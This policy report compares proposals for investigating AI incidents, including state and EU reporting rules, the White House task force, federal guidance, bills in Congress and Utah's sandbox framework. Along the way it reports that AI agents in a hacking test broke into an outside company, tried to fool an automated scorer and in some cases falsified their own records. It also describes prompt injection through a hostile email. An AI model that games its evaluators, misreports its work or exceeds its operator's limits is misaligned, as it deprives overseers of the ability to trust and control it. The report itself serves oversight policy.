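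Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The breach injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

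The deception condition looks easier to meet now than it did in July, when Arnold and Llerena wrote. At that time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every means they had of solving the task. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had aimed to fool the automated scorer, and that some had falsified their own records.

**The evaluation.** OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack systems in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met too.

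The catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to satisfy. An intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less serious than an event that kills 50 people. The dangerous hacking skill it arguably showed is probably not enough, because most improvements in AI models show the same, and the law presumably wasn't meant to require a report for each of them.

A report is required only if all the conditions are met, so a developer must decide how deceptive its agents were, and how much they increased the risk of a catastrophe, before it knows whether it has to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because a report is supposed to help the government answer such questions. Even a mandatory report would have given California little information, since existing laws require not much more than a date and a brief summary.

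Criminal law does not fill the gap. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and in this case it is not clear that any person did.

In Europe, OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, although Fischer and Presta doubt that it meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and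 Anthropic insufficient and asked for more information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

The EU AI Office's inquiry comes closest to a compulsory outside investigation of the 2026 intrusions. But it is an enforcement inquiry into whether the companies followed the AI Act, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. According to GovAI, EU law also doesn't require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with one another.

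### The White House process

The US government began asking for incident reports in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reports. A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a system for reporting breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

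The task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after that meeting, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Until Congress or an agency acts, a company that ignored the demand would risk angering the White House but would not necessarily break any law. The task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

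The day after the meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which defines an incident much more widely. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator had set, whether or not an outsider is harmed. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

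The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly count as a control incident, and the visa applications probably would too. EchoLeak, the flaw that let a hostile email extract private data from an office assistant, would not count, because the guidance treats an attacker's hidden instructions as instructions. That exclusion makes sense for studying agents that misbehave on their own, but a safety board would want to investigate both kinds of failure.

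The guidance also recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the causes, strengthen their controls before restarting, and work with independent auditors and evaluators. All ten practices are voluntary, so a company that deleted the evidence would not break any rule in the guidance.

### Proposals to investigate as well as report

An early proposal for an AI investigation agency came from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that Toner now directs. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed an independent board to investigate significant incidents and make recommendations, as the NTSB does. Under the same proposal, companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have a separate channel. Dixon and Frase had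 found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes giving the government much more power, but only over extreme threats. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. The developer might claim, for instance, that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it.

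A government agency would then investigate. Ortega would let it test the model extensively, examine some of its internals and read the relevant documents. The agency could also order every relevant developer to improve its security, including companies that had no part in the incident. These orders would solve the problem of ignored recommendations, but they would also give the agency, like any enforcer, an interest in defending its past decisions.

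The scheme has two other weaknesses. The developer writes the security case, so a company that made only modest claims in it would have fewer incidents to report. The scheme also covers only models that the public can use, although Ortega says the idea could extend to internal use. As written, it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

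Arnold and Llerena proposed a federal investigation agency in September 2026, after METR and Redwood published their report. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their plan, which is modeled on the NTSB. Investigators could demand documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. The law would clearly define what triggers an investigation, limit each investigation to the incident itself and protect certain confidential information. It could also give one agency priority over the others. The CSB lacked such priority when it was kept away from the site in West, Texas.

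GovAI's policy brief, published the same month, starts from the reporting laws and makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
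6. Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The fourth recommendation addresses the difficulty of identifying whose agents caused an incident, a problem that rarely arises with plane crashes. The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face five days before it learned whose agents were responsible. One solution might be for test agents to carry an identifier that the owner of any system they reach can read. An agent that was trying to hide could remove it, so developers would also need to record every outside address their agents contact. An investigator could then match those records with the victim's.

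The duty to preserve data would need to apply to every test from the start, because a company may take months to notice an incident, as Anthropic did with the false police tip. It should also cover the model, so that investigators can replay the incident.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would study attacks, near misses and gaps in federal regulation, but would not assign fault or liability.

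The bill's main weakness is its scope. Johnson's report says the board would review agent-led hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, so the board's lawyers would have to argue that it counts as critical infrastructure, or approach the case as a weakness in the AI supply chain. The Australian portal belongs to a foreign government. The visa applications reached a federal website, but the model filled in a form there without hacking anything. Transocean fought the CSB for years over the words "stationary source", and the wording of this board's scope could lead to similar disputes.

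In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the government's own AI agents. A board created by Congress would be harder to get rid of than the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members the government dismissed in 2025.

A bill that Sen. Warner's office (2026) published in July would give the executive branch more control. The Commerce Secretary would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days. The secretary and the heads of NIST and CISA would each choose at least one member, so the board might find it awkward to criticise any of the three.

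Most of the other AI bills concentrate on reporting, audits or enforcement:

- A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large frontier developers undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their most advanced models and to report serious safety incidents. Penalties could reach $20 million a day, according to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished.
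- Another House bill would have the Commerce Department set reporting thresholds. Companies would file a first report and add details later, according to Capitol Releases.

Audits would not replace investigations, because an auditor checks a company's arrangements against a standard, whereas an investigator starts from an event and asks what made it possible. By early December, according to the newsletter Transformer, the three main frontier AI proposals (including a revised bill from Trahan) would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would be well placed to notice an incident early, but not to explain why they had missed one.

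In July, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the administration to examine the Hugging Face breach with independent auditors, according to MeriTalk. A single investigation would have been quicker than creating a board, but the government would have had to start again after the next incident.

### Utah's smaller experiment

Utah could test AI incident investigations without waiting for Congress. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, which gives companies relief from certain rules while the state monitors how their products perform. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework that Michelle Sipics wrote for the office while at the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme. Under it, officials, developers and industry experts would investigate together when a generative AI tool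 caused harm, and companies in the sandbox would pledge to publish the findings.

A state can ask for this pledge because the companies want something in return. This would be harder with a frontier developer that doesn't need Utah's help. The framework also defines an incident as direct harm, so it would leave out near misses. Still, a few published investigations, such as one of a tool that gave unsafe advice, would give other states an example to follow, and mistakes in the procedure would do less damage in one state's program than in a national law.

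### The proposals compared

The table compares six of the proposals. A dash means that the published summary or news coverage leaves the point open.

| | CSET's hybrid system | Ortega's security regime | LawAI's federal agency | GovAI's reforms | Markey's board | Utah's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A significant AI incident | An event that weakens a security case | A serious AI incident that meets clear legal triggers | A sufficiently serious incident, including in testing | An agent-led hack of federal systems or critical infrastructure | Direct harm from a generative AI tool |
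| **Near misses** | – | Yes | Reporting before harm occurs | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Compulsory powers** | Mandatory reports | 24-hour notice; access to evidence | Documents, testimony and preservation | Mandatory reports and preservation | Subpoenas | – |
| **Model access** | – | Extensive testing, some access to internals | Examination of the systems involved | – | – | – |
| **Confidentiality** | – | – | Legal protection for certain information | Trial of safe harbours | – | – |
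| **Independence** | Independent board | Government agency that also orders changes | Federal agency modelled on the NTSB | Independent investigators | Five members, with a party limit | State office working with developers |
| **Enforcement** | Recommendations | Can order security improvements | – | Follow-up on developers' plans | No finding of fault or liability | Focus on prevention |
| **Publication** | Lessons for industry and the public | – | Public findings, as at the NTSB | Lessons shared across industry | – | Companies pledge to publish |

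The rules on model access and confidentiality have the most gaps, although AI companies would probably fight hardest over both. A subpoena for documents does not clearly let an investigator run an unreleased model a few hundred times. If Congress wants investigators to be able to do that, it should say so in the law.

### Where the proposals disagree

**A new agency or an existing regulator.** *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study of nine reporting systems in other industries, discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies. A regulator already has staff and powers, and the AI Office sent its first requests about three weeks after its powers took effect. A new American board would first need a law, a budget and five Senate confirmations. But a regulator may have contributed to the incident it investigates. The two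 could also work together, with the regulator receiving the first report and passing it to a separate investigator.

The state laws cover only companies that train the most capable models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this is too narrow. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a computer worm that ran on publicly available AI models and changed its strategy as it spread. People can use such models without a frontier developer's permission, and the developer may never learn of the harm. Matias and Zhang are right about reporting, because each extra report adds little to the cost of a wide system. Investigations are expensive, so a board would need to be more selective, but it should choose incidents by how serious they were and how much others could learn from them, regardless of who trained the model.

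States have acted first, and a future Congress could leave them as the only authorities with reporting laws. But Dixon and Frase warn that separate state systems tend to produce inconsistent data. Arnold and Llerena add that states often lack the expertise and standing to deal with national security, and criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of what companies report. An incident may also involve a developer in California, a contractor abroad and a victim in New York. A federal investigator could follow the evidence more easily than a state one, but would still need agreements with other governments.

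It makes sense to send the few AI incidents involving weapons or foreign spies to security officials and to investigate the rest in public. The director of national intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and the NSA helped write the federal guidance. Security agencies can protect secrets and already employ hacking experts. But they are used to keeping their findings secret, whereas a safety board has to publish enough for other companies to fix the same fault. Ortega deliberately leaves out lesser harms, so investigators under a regime like this would learn nothing from a minor mistake such as the visa applications.

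### Objections

The most familiar complaint is duplication. Republicans in Congress say the government isn't enforcing the laws it already has, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). A developer could soon have to report one intrusion to three states, the AI Office and the White House, each with its own deadline. That is a good argument for one shared form but a weaker one against an investigator, because none of those recipients has to find out why the intrusion happened and publish the answer.

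A board would also cost money, although the CSB's budget of $14.4 million a year is small for a federal agency. The time companies spend on reporting may matter more, since it takes engineers away from repairs. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. Companies could also combine minor events in periodic reports.

**Leaks** are a more serious risk. A file on an AI intrusion could explain how to repeat it, and a board that collected such files from every developer would attract spies and criminals. Having investigators work on the company's premises would reduce this risk but not remove it. The risk has to be weighed against that of the present arrangement, in which other companies may keep using a faulty test setup because nobody has told them it is faulty. Even the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident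 Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an industry paper, calls for timely notification of those who can act.

An investigator doesn't impose rules, and its findings would help legislators write better ones. Critics can also object that it is **too early for rules**, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among the subjects that still need work. That objection has more force against detailed definitions in a statute. California wrote "deceptive techniques" into its law before anyone had seen an incident like the one at Hugging Face, and only the legislature can now change the wording. Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency update the definition.

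Compulsory powers were already controversial in 2024, when senators considered letting a cyber review board issue subpoenas. The Washington Times (2024) reported that one witness opposed the idea. Another, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, replied that subpoenas would be useful where companies had profits to protect. OpenAI's initial decision not to collect more data for METR and Redwood supports Herr's argument.

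### How many cases could a board handle?

A body of the CSB's size could probably complete four to six full investigations of AI incidents a year. With 42 staff, the CSB finished four investigations in fiscal 2025 and sent teams to six new accidents. That is seven to ten staff-years and $2.4 million to $3.6 million per case. These figures are slightly too high, because the same staff also wrote 81 short summaries and followed up old recommendations. HSSIB published 16 reports with just under 50 staff, or about three staff-years each. At that rate, 42 people could produce about 14 reports, though these would be broader and less technically detailed.

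A board could also mix full investigations with short inquiries. METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI took three people about four weeks, or roughly a quarter of a staff-year. A public board also needs lawyers and managers, so a full staff-year per short inquiry seems a safer assumption. With its staff split evenly between the two types, the board could complete about two full investigations and 20 short inquiries each year.

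The cost of model access might limit a board more than staffing does. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Twenty inquiries on that scale would cost a board $8 million, more than half of the CSB's budget, unless developers had to provide the access or the board ran open-weight models on its own computers.

AI companies disclosed at least ten intrusions into outside systems in 2026. A board could have investigated all of them, especially as several involved the same contractor and could have formed one case. But the RCA2 guidance for hospitals puts near misses at 10 to 300 times the number of accidents. If that range applied to AI, ten intrusions would imply 100 to 3,000 near misses. It may not apply, but even the low end is far more than 42 people could investigate, so the law would have to let the board choose its cases.
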